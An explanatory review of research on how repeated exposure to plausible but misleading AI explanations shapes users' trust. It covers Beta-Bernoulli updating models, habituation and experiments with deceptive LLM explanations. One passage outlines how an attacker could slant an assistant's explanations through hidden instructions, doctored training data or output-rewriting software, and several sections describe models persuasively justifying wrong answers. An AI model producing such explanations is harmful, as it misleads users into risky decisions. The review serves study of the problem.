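# How repeated exposure to misleading AI explanations changes users' trust

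## Misleading explanations and the ways trust can change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT usually give reasons along with their answers. The large language models behind them generate text from patterns in a vast body of writing, and they can produce a fluent reason for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. A *misleading explanation* is a plausible justification that makes a wrong answer more believable, whether or not anyone intended it. Much of the research examines how one such explanation affects one decision. It is less clear how repeated exposure affects people who use the same assistant day after day. They might learn to tell good answers from bad, come to doubt everything the assistant produces, stop reading the reasons, or not change at all.

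Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant says she can, and explains that ibuprofen hardly changes the amount of warfarin in the blood. The explanation may be roughly true, and it sounds like something a pharmacist might say, but the answer is wrong. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and impairs clotting, so taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding even if the warfarin level stays the same. She takes the tablets and has no bleeding, as is often the case after a dose or two. The next morning she asks the assistant another question, this time about a missed dose.

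She has had no *ground-truth feedback*, which means being told the correct answer after deciding. As far as she can see, the assistant helped. So if there is any *carryover* (the effect of one encounter with the AI on trust in the next), it may well raise her trust when it should lower it.

### Where a misleading explanation comes from

The sentence about warfarin levels could have appeared on her screen for several reasons. The simplest is an honest error, honest only in the sense that no person was trying to deceive her. The system got the pharmacology wrong, and the explanation gives its mistaken reasons. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed fictitious precedents from an AI system.

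An explanation has a different fault, unfaithfulness, when it does not match the process that produced the answer. Perhaps the model answered "yes" because similar questions in its training text mostly had that answer, then added the remark about blood levels because such remarks tend to follow a "yes". Faithful and unfaithful explanations can each accompany a right or wrong answer, so a user who somehow established that the explanation was faithful would still not know whether to take the tablets. The long "reasoning" text that some assistants display does not establish whether an explanation is faithful because, as Biswas and Lin note, such text does not reveal the internal computation.

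An *adversarial explanation* is a misleading explanation intended to make the user accept a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, describe an attacker who controls how the explanation frames the answer but doesn't change the question or the displayed answer. The attacker might give the model hidden instructions, retrain it on doctored examples, or install software that rewrites its text before it reaches the user. Their scenarios are a clinical decision tool and a financial assistant, where a user without expertise has little besides the explanation for judging the answer.

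The woman with the sore back probably couldn't tell these apart from the text alone, because the same sentence could come from any of them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for assigned answers, some right and some wrong, to questions about physics, probability and logic. Participants were unsure whether the false claims they met came from malicious instruction or good-faith error. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on which statements were misleading, which they defined as technically true but pushing the listener towards the wrong answer (the warfarin sentence is a fair example). When two of them independently coded 140 conversations for this and other categories, their agreement on misleading statements was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with a median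 of 0.62 for the other categories.

An assistant's answer also usually lacks the material a user would need to check it. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 real exchanges with AI assistants. In about three quarters of them, a user was replying to a checkable claim. Within that subset, the assistants invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of their answers and included a web address in 1.33%. Users visibly asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. The true rate of checking may be higher, since the transcripts don't show when users look something up elsewhere.

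The source of an error determines what a user should learn from it, even when she cannot see that source. An unintentional error about drug interactions gives her reason to doubt the assistant on drug interactions, but perhaps not much reason to doubt it on missed doses. But an attacker can choose which answers to corrupt, so a month of good answers is then weak evidence about the next one.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

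*Trust* is a user's stated willingness to accept what the AI says, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. *Reliance* is what the user does: she follows the advice, or moves her own answer towards it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws the line in much the same place, with trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) (XAI is short for explainable AI) argues that the two call for different instruments, questionnaires for the attitude and behavioural measures for the behaviour. A common behavioural measure is the weight of advice:

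weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a user first guesses 100, the AI advises 200, and she settles on 150, she has moved half the distance to the advice, so its weight is 0.5. Yes-or-no answers have no such distance to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that counting how often users agree with the AI, as an alternative, mixes together people who changed their answer because of the advice and people who would have given that answer anyway. Asking for an answer both before and after the advice separates the two groups, and 20 of the 22 studies the paper reviewed did this.

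Users' trust ratings often don't match their behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how experiments measure trust, found this mismatch in several of the studies it covered. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated with following the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even this modest link is uncertain, because the paper also reports negative correlations within its separate conditions, which are hard to reconcile with a positive pooled correlation unless the groups differed considerably. In a starker case from Jones and colleagues, participants rated an assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its answer on 61% of the final questions.

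Raees and Papangelis point out that people may think poorly of a system and have to use it anyway. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used think-aloud sessions and interviews to study students' choices. The students complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, but still relied on the AI heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, apparently because social barriers kept them from approaching these experts. Also, a trust rating usually concerns the assistant in general, while a decision concerns one answer and the argument for it. A wary user can still find that argument convincing, especially if she was hoping for a yes. So a fall in ratings does not establish that people have stopped taking bad advice. The field's terminology can obscure the difference between ratings and decisions. For example, Fan and colleagues call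 their trust measure "behavioral", though it consists of users' ratings on a 7-point scale.

*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust and how trustworthy the system really is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this idea presupposes an oracle that knows which outputs are correct. Something close to an oracle exists for questions about warfarin and ibuprofen. But when a person asks how to invest her savings, there may be no way to know the correct answer on the day she decides, and if talking to the assistant changes what she wants from the money, the standard for a correct answer changes too. Experiments on calibration need questions with known answers, so their results apply most safely to other questions of that kind.

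A user's trust can also be well calibrated overall even if she can't tell which answers are right. If an assistant is right 70% of the time and she accepts 70% of its answers at random, her acceptance rate matches its accuracy, but she also accepts 70% of its mistakes. She lacks *discrimination*, the gap between a user's trust in right answers and in wrong ones. The counterpart in behaviour is appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

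### The courses trust can take

The table shows ways a user's trust might change over some weeks with an assistant that gives both right and wrong answers. Her mean trust, on a 7-point scale, starts at 5.0 for right answers and 4.5 for wrong ones. The figures are illustrative, and the last column assumes that two-thirds of the answers are wrong.

| Course | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Discrimination | Average trust |
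|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.67 |
| Recalibration | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| General erosion | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.67 |
| Habituation | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 4.93 |
| No change | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.67 |

*Recalibration* brings a user's trust closer to the system's real accuracy. She gets better at discriminating between individual answers: she keeps trusting the right ones and stops trusting the wrong ones. In *general erosion*, her trust falls for right and wrong answers alike, so her discrimination does not improve. In *habituation*, she pays less attention to the explanations and notices fewer errors, and her trust in wrong answers gradually rises towards her trust in right ones.

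When two thirds of the answers are wrong, recalibration and general erosion both lower average trust by exactly one point, though one user has acquired a useful skill and the other only trusts the assistant less. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, average trust ends at 5 − 2*w* under recalibration and at 4 − 0.5*w* under general erosion. With half the answers wrong, erosion produces the lower average (3.75 against 4.0). With three quarters wrong, the proportion in the forty-task study by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, recalibration does (3.5 against about 3.6). The average can also fall when the user has not changed at all, because more of the later answers are wrong. Researchers therefore need separate trust figures for right and wrong answers to tell these cases apart.

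If an assistant is wrong two times in three, a user who comes to trust all its answers less is better calibrated in the sense that her trust is closer to the assistant's overall accuracy. But she still cannot tell which answers are correct, and she has become more likely to reject the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

*Desensitisation* occurs when each error a user notices lowers her trust less than the last, for example by 0.8 points, then 0.5, then 0.2. It does not fit in the table because it concerns errors that she does notice. To observe it, researchers have to know which errors she noticed and what she thought of the assistant before and after each one. Even with that information, a shrinking drop may have another cause. Ratings cannot fall below the bottom of the scale, and someone who already expects mistakes learns less from one more. Formal updating rules can produce this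 second pattern even if her reactions have not dulled.

### Telling habituation from fatigue and desensitisation

The habituation row in the table could equally describe a user who has grown fond of the assistant. A decline in attention distinguishes habituation from fondness, but trust ratings do not measure attention. The term comes from research on animal and human behaviour. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) defines habituation as a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and does not involve sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue or motor fatigue.

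Habituation has to be distinguished from fatigue because a tired user also reads less. The standard way to separate the two is to change the stimulus. If a user has been skimming identical grey boxes and starts reading again when the explanation appears in a new form, she had habituated to the old form. If she skims the new one too, she is more likely tired. Giving her a break is a weaker test because tired people also recover with rest. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists at least partial recovery among the characteristics of habituation when the stimulus stays away for a while. It also lists a faster or deeper decline when the stimulus comes more often, and after several rounds of repetition and recovery. If explanations follow this pattern, someone who consults an assistant twenty times a day should stop reading its reasons sooner than someone who consults it weekly.

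Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats looking for evidence as a choice weighed against time and effort. A user who has concluded that the explanations never help her may also skip them deliberately. Changing the format does not rule this out, because she too might glance at a new format to see whether it is any better.

Psychologists do not entirely separate the terms "habituation" and "desensitisation". According to *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies in healthy people, various fields have called habituation "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue", although the current definition excludes fatigue. Desensitisation usually refers to emotion. *Desensitized gamers?*, on violent video games, describes it as weaker emotional reactions to initially unpleasant stimuli after repeated exposure. But *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* uses "affective habituation"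 for a progressive decline in emotional and other responses to a repeated stimulus, and traces the study of it to systematic desensitisation, a treatment for phobias. For AI explanations, the useful distinction is between failing to notice an error and noticing it without much reaction, because a more conspicuous warning might help with the first but would probably do little for the second.

Studies of AI often use the terms even more loosely. Fan and colleagues write that users may "adapt, habituate, or desensitize" to persuasive framing as exposure accumulates. They collected trust ratings and users' reasons for them, but did not measure attention through, for example, reading time or eye movements. Their data could therefore show that trust changed, but not that habituation caused the change.

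## Models of how trust is updated

After some weeks of questions, the woman who takes warfarin will have an idea of how often her assistant is right. Formal models usually reduce trust to this idea, which they represent as an expected accuracy between 0 and 1 that changes with each success or failure the user sees. This leaves out her willingness to accept the answers, but it is easy to calculate with and can show how someone could encounter repeated errors and come to trust the assistant more.

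### The Beta–Bernoulli rule

The usual model assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that the assistant has a fixed accuracy unknown to the user. A Beta distribution, which is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, represents how plausible she finds each possible accuracy. Every success she sees shifts the curve up and every failure shifts it down. The mean of the curve is the accuracy she expects of the next answer:

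expected accuracy = (*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the accuracy she expected before seeing any answers, *c* is the number of right answers she has seen since, and *f* is the number of wrong ones. *S* is the weight of her prior expectation, measured in answers. If *p* is 0.7 and *S* is 10, she starts out as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. A right answer then raises her expectation to 8/11, or 0.73, and a wrong one lowers it to 7/11, or 0.64. If *S* were 100, a wrong answer would lower it only to 0.69.

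Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call the prior weight "stickiness". They estimated it by asking participants what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer, since a bigger jump implies a smaller *S*. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), their reanalysis of the same data, explains that they usually set *S* to 10 when the replies gave no coherent estimate. The examples below follow that convention, so their *S* of 10 does not describe a typical user. Participants in the experiment moved their beliefs only about half as far as the updating rule implies, and 67.3% of their reports did not change at all after feedback.

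### What undetected errors do

For example, a user with *p* = 0.7 and *S* = 10 might receive 40 answers, of which 30 are wrong. If she learns of every error, *c* is 10 and *f* is 30, and her expected accuracy falls to (7 + 10) ÷ 50 = 0.34. This is still a little too high because of her prior, but it is closer to the assistant's real accuracy of 0.25.

If she notices only 20% of the errors and counts the rest as successes, she counts six failures and 34 successes, and the accuracy she expects from the assistant rises to (7 + 34) ÷ 50 = 0.82. In this model, a misleading explanation does harm twice, because it leads her to accept a wrong answer and then to count that answer as evidence that the assistant is accurate.

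If *d* is the share of errors she notices, the accuracy she expects after the 40 answers is (47 − 30*d*) ÷ 50. This is below 0.70 only if *d* is above 0.4, so her trust falls only if she notices more than 12 of the 30 errors. Giving the prior more weight slows the change in her trust but doesn't alter this threshold. In general, trust falls when *w* × *d* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *w* is again the share of wrong answers. This means the user has to see failures more often than she expected to. Users with higher initial trust therefore need to notice fewer errors before they lose trust, and a user who began at 0.9 would do so after noticing about 13% of them.

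The calculation assumes that she never mistakes a correct answer for an error. If she wrongly rejects two of the ten correct answers, her expected accuracy ends at 0.78 instead of 0.82, and the threshold for noticing real errors drops from 40% to 33%. False alarms can lower trust even when a user has no skill at spotting errors. A user who doubts answers at random loses trust once she doubts more than 30% of them, and the result is general erosion.

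The model also assumes that the user forgets nothing. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adds an ageing factor, which reduces the weight of old experience. If every earlier answer loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives, the user who learns of every error ends at 0.26 and the one who notices a fifth of them ends at 0.85. Both figures are more extreme than before because the moderate prior also loses weight. The 40% threshold still holds if the errors are evenly spread, but the order of the answers now matters. An error the user noticed twenty answers ago keeps only 12% of its weight, so a run of plausible answers can largely erase its effect on trust.

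A more contestable assumption is that an unchecked answer counts as a success. A stricter user might check 20% of the answers, find six wrong and two right, and ignore the other 32. Her expected accuracy would fall to (7 + 2) ÷ 18 = 0.50, although she detected no more errors than the user who ended at 0.82. Most of that user's gain therefore comes from counting unchecked answers as successes. The stricter user would also end above 0.70 if she counted each unchecked answer as more than three-eighths of a success.

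Finally, the rule uses one expected accuracy for the whole assistant, so it cannot represent discrimination, in which a user learns to pick out the wrong answers. A model of that would need separate counts, perhaps for questions about drug interactions and about missed doses, or for answers with and without a source.

### Adding habituation and desensitisation

The model represents habituation as a detection rate that declines with exposure, and desensitisation as a weight on failures that shrinks with each one the user notices. In the table, three in four answers are wrong throughout, and every user starts at 0.70 with *S* = 10. The habituating user would certainly notice an error in the first answer, and her chance of noticing one falls by 5% with each answer after that. The desensitised user notices every error, but each counts for 10% less than the one before. These rates are invented,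 and the figures are averages that assume evenly spread errors.

| Answers seen | Every error noticed | Habituation | Desensitisation | 20% of errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Under either process, the trust curve is a shallow U. Trust falls while users still notice errors, then recovers even though the assistant has not improved. The habituating user's trust is back above 0.70 by the 46th answer. On average she will notice only fifteen errors however long she continues, while her count of apparent successes keeps growing. The desensitised user takes about twice as long to recover, but this depends entirely on the chosen rates, and with other rates she would recover first. A researcher who saw only the average trust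 curve could not tell which process had produced it, and might even conclude that users had forgiven the assistant or that it had improved. The model assumes that people pay less attention to explanations over time, so whether they really do needs to be measured.

The user who notices every error also reacts less to later errors. Her first revealed error lowers her expectation by 0.06. An error in the fortieth answer lowers it by less than 0.01, even though she gives it full weight, because it is one observation among fifty. Shrinking reactions suggest desensitisation only if they shrink faster than hers do.

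### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, collected trust ratings after every answer. Seventy-five participants studied 150 pictures and then took 40 recognition tests. In each test they chose the picture they remembered from a pair, saw which one an automated aid recommended, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was right. Because there were only two options, this also told them whether the aid had been right. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

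According to Yang and colleagues, a chapter by Yang, Guo and Schemanske summarises such findings as three regularities. Continuity means trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means a failure moves trust more than a success does. Stabilisation means trust settles as a person keeps using the same system. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) had already reported stabilisation in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*. Evidence for the first two is older. In a simulated pasteurising plant that Lee and Moray built in the early 1990s, trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

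In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescriptions with the help of an AI that was right about 79% of the time. After each decision, they learned whether they and the AI had been correct. Trust ratings close together in time were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the gap widened. A correct prediction shifted trust by 2.98 points on average, and an incorrect one by 15.80. The shifts became smaller with experience, by about 0.4 points with each further error and 0.04 with each further success.

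Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it whenever trust is above one half, even if the user weighs both equally. If she expects an accuracy of 0.79, a failure differs from her expectation by 0.79 and a success by only 0.21, so the failure changes her trust about 3.8 times as much. The pharmacists' figures of 15.80 for a failure and 2.98 for a success therefore don't show that they weigh failures five times as heavily.

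To find out whether there is a real bias as well, researchers have to estimate the weights separately. Guo and Yang (2020) did so in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, using ratings from 39 people who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones. In their version each success adds *w*ₛ to the count of successes and each failure adds *w*_f to the count of failures. For a system with true reliability *r*, trust then settles at

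*r* × *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

which is below *r* if failures weigh more. The fitted weights were generally larger for failures, so the bias seems to be real. It may also be fairly modest. In the picture-recognition experiment, final trust averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. If these ratings had settled, and if one may read them as probabilities, they imply that a failure weighed somewhere between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success.

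A negativity bias partly makes up for missed errors. If failures weigh two and a half times as much as successes, the user who notices a fifth of the errors ends at 41 ÷ 59 = 0.69 instead of 0.82, and her 40% threshold falls to just under 20%. But 0.69 is still far above the true figure of 0.25, and the bias only affects errors she has noticed.

How much trust users lose after noticing an error also depends on its consequences. In the picture experiment, participants whose first choice was right lost 5.0 points of trust when the aid's bad advice led them to a wrong final answer, but 3.7 when they kept their own answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that does no harm. The woman with the sore back might also be more forgiving if she learned about ibuprofen only after taking two tablets without any problems. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's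 first answer had been wrong (1.9 points against 1.2). If a misleading explanation persuades a user that her own correct answer was wrong, she may therefore trust the assistant more because she believes it corrected her.

Guo and Yang's model predicted most participants' trust ratings well, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But some people's trust changed unpredictably, and four participants almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. A bigger limitation for this report's question is that the model assumes users see at once whether the system succeeded, as they did in the recognition and pharmacy experiments. The three regularities therefore describe responses to visible successes and failures. Applying them to errors that nobody points out assumes that an apparent success affects trust just as a real one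 does. That seems likely, since the user cannot tell the difference, but these experiments did not test it.

If the assumption holds, stabilisation is a problem because settled trust responds less to newly discovered errors. Consider the user whose trust reached 0.82 because 24 errors went unnoticed. If she now discovered one more error, her trust would fall only to 0.80 under the rule. The same discovery at the start would have lowered it three or four times as much.

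### Suspicion, presumed truth and repetition

A drop of 0.02 looks too small for someone who has just learned that her pharmacist disagrees with the assistant about a bleeding risk. The rule counts the discovery as one bad answer among many, but she may well question the others too. If she correctly rechecked all forty, her expectation would fall from 0.82 to about 0.34. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayesian updating would suggest.

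Slow recovery is another possible sign of suspicion. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust in an automated system at successive road intersections. Trust grew at first, fell when reliability dropped, and grew again once the system was reliable, but more slowly than the first time. Suspicion could explain the slower growth, but so could simple accumulation. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, which doesn't include suspicion, with *p* = 0.7 and *S* = 10, ten successes raise expected accuracy by 0.15. After five failures, another ten successes raise it by only 0.09.

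Suspicion can recalibrate users' trust if it makes them look things up and catch more real errors, but it can erode their trust in general if it only makes them warier.

People's habit of presuming that what they hear is true has the opposite effect. This habit is central to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are so poor at spotting lies. According to the theory, people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative. They start to doubt when something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to deceive, an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from a third party. The default serves people well because most of what they hear is honest, but it also leads them to believe competent lies.

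The theory is about honesty between people, and an AI error often involves no lie, so it applies only loosely to assistants. Still, it could explain why a user might count unchecked answers as successes, the step that raised expected accuracy to 0.82. A fluent explanation might contribute to this because an answer that comes with a coherent reason lacks one of the usual prompts for doubt. On this account, trust would rise through a series of unnoticed errors and then drop when one finally gave the user cause to doubt, rather than decline smoothly as errors accumulate.

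The illusory truth effect also favours the assistant, but in fewer cases. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements in several sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose over the sessions for repeated statements but not for new ones. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

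The effect concerns repeated exposure to one claim, but the user in the worked example meets forty different claims from one source. A false remark about warfarin levels does not make a false remark about missed doses more familiar. The effect also concerns belief in a statement, while the Beta–Bernoulli rule models confidence in its source. The effect does apply if she asks about ibuprofen again next month and gets the same wrong reason, which will then sound more plausible and be harder to recognise as an error. Stock phrases such as "studies have shown" may also become more persuasive as they become familiar, and so make the new claims they introduce more persuasive. Testing this would require an experiment that compares new false claims in familiar and unfamiliar wording.

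## Experiments on misleading explanations

Applying the Beta–Bernoulli rule requires knowing what share of the errors a user notices. That share depends on how convincing the explanations are, and perhaps on how many the user has already read. Researchers have studied the first influence much more than the second.

### How far one explanation shifts a belief

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked participants in the United States to judge 20 statements. Some people judged news headlines and others judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3,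 an early large language model from OpenAI. Everyone received both honest and deceptive verdicts and learned only at the end that some were deceptive.

A deceptive label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points to these shifts, increasing each by somewhat less than half. The researchers generated several explanations for each of 40 headlines and kept those that best fitted the headline, leaving 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. Explanations from an assistant that errs unintentionally are not selected this way, so they may be less convincing on average.

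Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like false news, may benefit from novelty and emotional content. A simpler possibility is that the rating scale allowed larger changes after deceptive explanations. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can raise the rating by at most one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings tend to be roughly right, deceptive explanations can usually change them more. The comparison between deceptive labels with and without explanations avoids this problem because both push ratings in the same direction.

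Participants found explanations less credible, and were deceived less, when the reasons did not support the conclusion. The explanation about warfarin has this fault, but the woman with the sore back would need to know some pharmacology to notice it. Being reflective may not help much, since participants who did better on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not detectably harder to deceive.

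An earlier preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations, while the published paper's abstract reports 589 participants and 11,780 observations. The smaller figures seem to cover only the headlines, which are the source of the effects above. The published analysis also mentions 12,200 ratings of trivia statements. At 20 statements per person, these would add about 610 participants, bringing the total close to the preprint's.

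Each participant judged 20 statements in random order, so the experiment could in principle show whether later deceptions worked less well than earlier ones. But the regression models that Danry and colleagues describe have no term for a statement's place in the sequence, and the researchers measured trust in the AI only once, after the last statement. Participants who trusted the AI more moved further towards a deceptive label, but this may be because trust led them to follow the label or because they came to trust a system whose verdicts had persuaded them.

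### Trust in right and wrong answers over forty questions

Fan and colleagues came closer to testing repeated exposure. They recruited 205 adults from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions in random order, drawn from a set that researchers use to test language models. Each question came with the AI's answer and an explanation of up to 200 words. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for each question and picked a reason for the rating.

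The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to write persuasive explanations for both right and wrong answers. Smaller models then rated how convincing each explanation was, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones. The procedure they describe does not include telling participants whether the AI's answers were right. Participants also did not give their own answers before or after seeing the AI's, so the study measures trust but not reliance.

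Fan and colleagues summarise their results with a "trust miscalibration gap", which is trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones, or discrimination with the sign reversed. In their formula, right answers come with explanations that use no persuasive technique, but in the experiment, the explanations for right and wrong answers were built from the same template. The experiment therefore tests whether people can tell a persuasive case for a right answer from a persuasive case for a wrong one. It is less informative about how much trust the persuasion adds, which Danry and colleagues could estimate because some of their participants saw labels without explanations.

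Participants attributed about 65% of their trust ratings to the explanation, for both right and wrong answers. The main result is that mean trust in these ratings was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is −0.05 to 0.18 in the latest version of the paper, which accounts for each person giving many ratings. When participants said they had relied on prior knowledge, mean trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. A smaller group of ratings was based on trust in AI itself, and mean trust in these was low for both right (3.98) and wrong (4.03) answers.

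Participants chose their reason along with their rating, so the results do not show that people who read the explanation cannot detect errors while people who use their knowledge can. Suppose a pharmacist reads that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, sees the mistake, and gives the answer a 1. She will probably say that she relied on what she already knew, so her rating will not count in the explanation group. That group loses many ratings from people who caught the error, and some of the near-equality therefore comes from how the researchers divided the data. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the option that seems to correspond to prior knowledge was "confidence in the answer", and people naturally give high trust ratings to answers they feel confident in.

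The comparison across all ratings avoids this sorting. Mean trust was 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones, so participants trusted right answers more, but only by 0.37 points on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by nearly two. The average also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of question. The table uses figures from the latest version of the paper, some calculated from its regression coefficients.

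| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 4.97 | 3.68 | 1.29 |
| Medium difficulty | 4.88 | 4.79 | 0.09 |
| High difficulty | 4.53 | 4.73 | −0.20 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | 1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | 1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | 1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | 0.08 |
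| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | −0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | −0.51 |

On easy questions, participants distinguished well between right and wrong answers. On hard questions, and on questions about health and business, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Ignorance alone would not produce this, because people who cannot tell the difference should trust both equally. Perhaps the right answers to hard exam questions tend to look odd, while the people who set the exams choose wrong answers that look sensible. If so, an explanation can more easily persuade people when the answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone and plausible statistics increased trust in wrong answers about health and business, but explanations of right answers used the same techniques.

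Wrong answers outnumber right ones by about five to one in mathematics but only two and a half to one in health, so the mix of subjects differs between right and wrong answers. Weighting the subjects the same way for both changes overall discrimination only from 0.38 to 0.41. The two versions of the paper also differ slightly on politics and history. The earlier version has 990 ratings of wrong answers there, with a mean of 3.82, and the latest has 867, with a mean of 3.71, but the pattern is the same in both.

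Fan and colleagues also tested explanations that combined different kinds of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The largest gap in favor of wrong answers came when the explanation went step by step, cited sources or statistics, kept a neutral tone and used visual formatting. Participants then trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. The largest gap in the other direction came when the explanation combined an analogy with a formal proof, and participants trusted wrong answers 3.51 points less. These extremes are probably exaggerated. The design allows up to 126 combinations, which leaves about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones for each, and the highest and lowest of many noisy averages depend heavily on chance.

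Some groups of users were better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants aged 18 to 24, who made up 84 of the 205, rated right answers only 0.14 points higher than wrong ones. For most of the older groups, the gap was around half a point. It was also about half a point for people with at least a bachelor's degree, but about a quarter of a point for people without one.

Fan and colleagues list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. Those who said they strongly trusted AI did trust wrong answers more than sceptics did, but they also distinguished best between right and wrong answers, with mean trust ratings of 5.78 and 4.61 respectively. Only about five people were in this group, so neither result is strong evidence.

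### Change over the session

Trust in an answer hardly depended on whether the previous answer had been right. Participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.38 on average after another wrong answer and 4.40 after a right one. Their trust in right answers averaged 4.75 in both cases. Fan and colleagues conclude that short-term carryover is minimal.

But without feedback, a wrong answer could lower participants' next rating only if they noticed something wrong with it, and the small overall gap suggests that they often did not. Noticing an error would also have a small effect. By a rough estimate from the Beta–Bernoulli rule with a prior weight of 10, counting an answer as an error rather than a success lowers expected accuracy by about 0.04 on average over a session of 40 questions. This equals 0.24 points if expected accuracy from 0 to 1 spans the full rating scale.

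The gap in the ratings suggests that participants doubted wrong answers perhaps ten percentage points more often than right ones. If so, a wrong answer would lower the next rating by about 0.02 points on average. The experiment could not have detected such a small effect, because with this number of ratings, chance alone could shift the comparison by 0.1 points either way. The results do count against a much stronger reaction, such as participants becoming generally suspicious after most wrong answers.

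Trust fell slightly over the whole session. Fan and colleagues fitted a model in which participants start from different levels of trust but share the same slope. The slope was −0.005 points per task, a fall of about 0.2 points from the first question to the last. Given the slope's standard error of 0.002, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 points.

Their graph of average trust drops by twice as much, from 4.9 at the beginning to 4.5 towards the end. However, each average on the graph comes from at most 205 ratings, so its margin of error is about 0.25. The slope is the better estimate because it uses every question.

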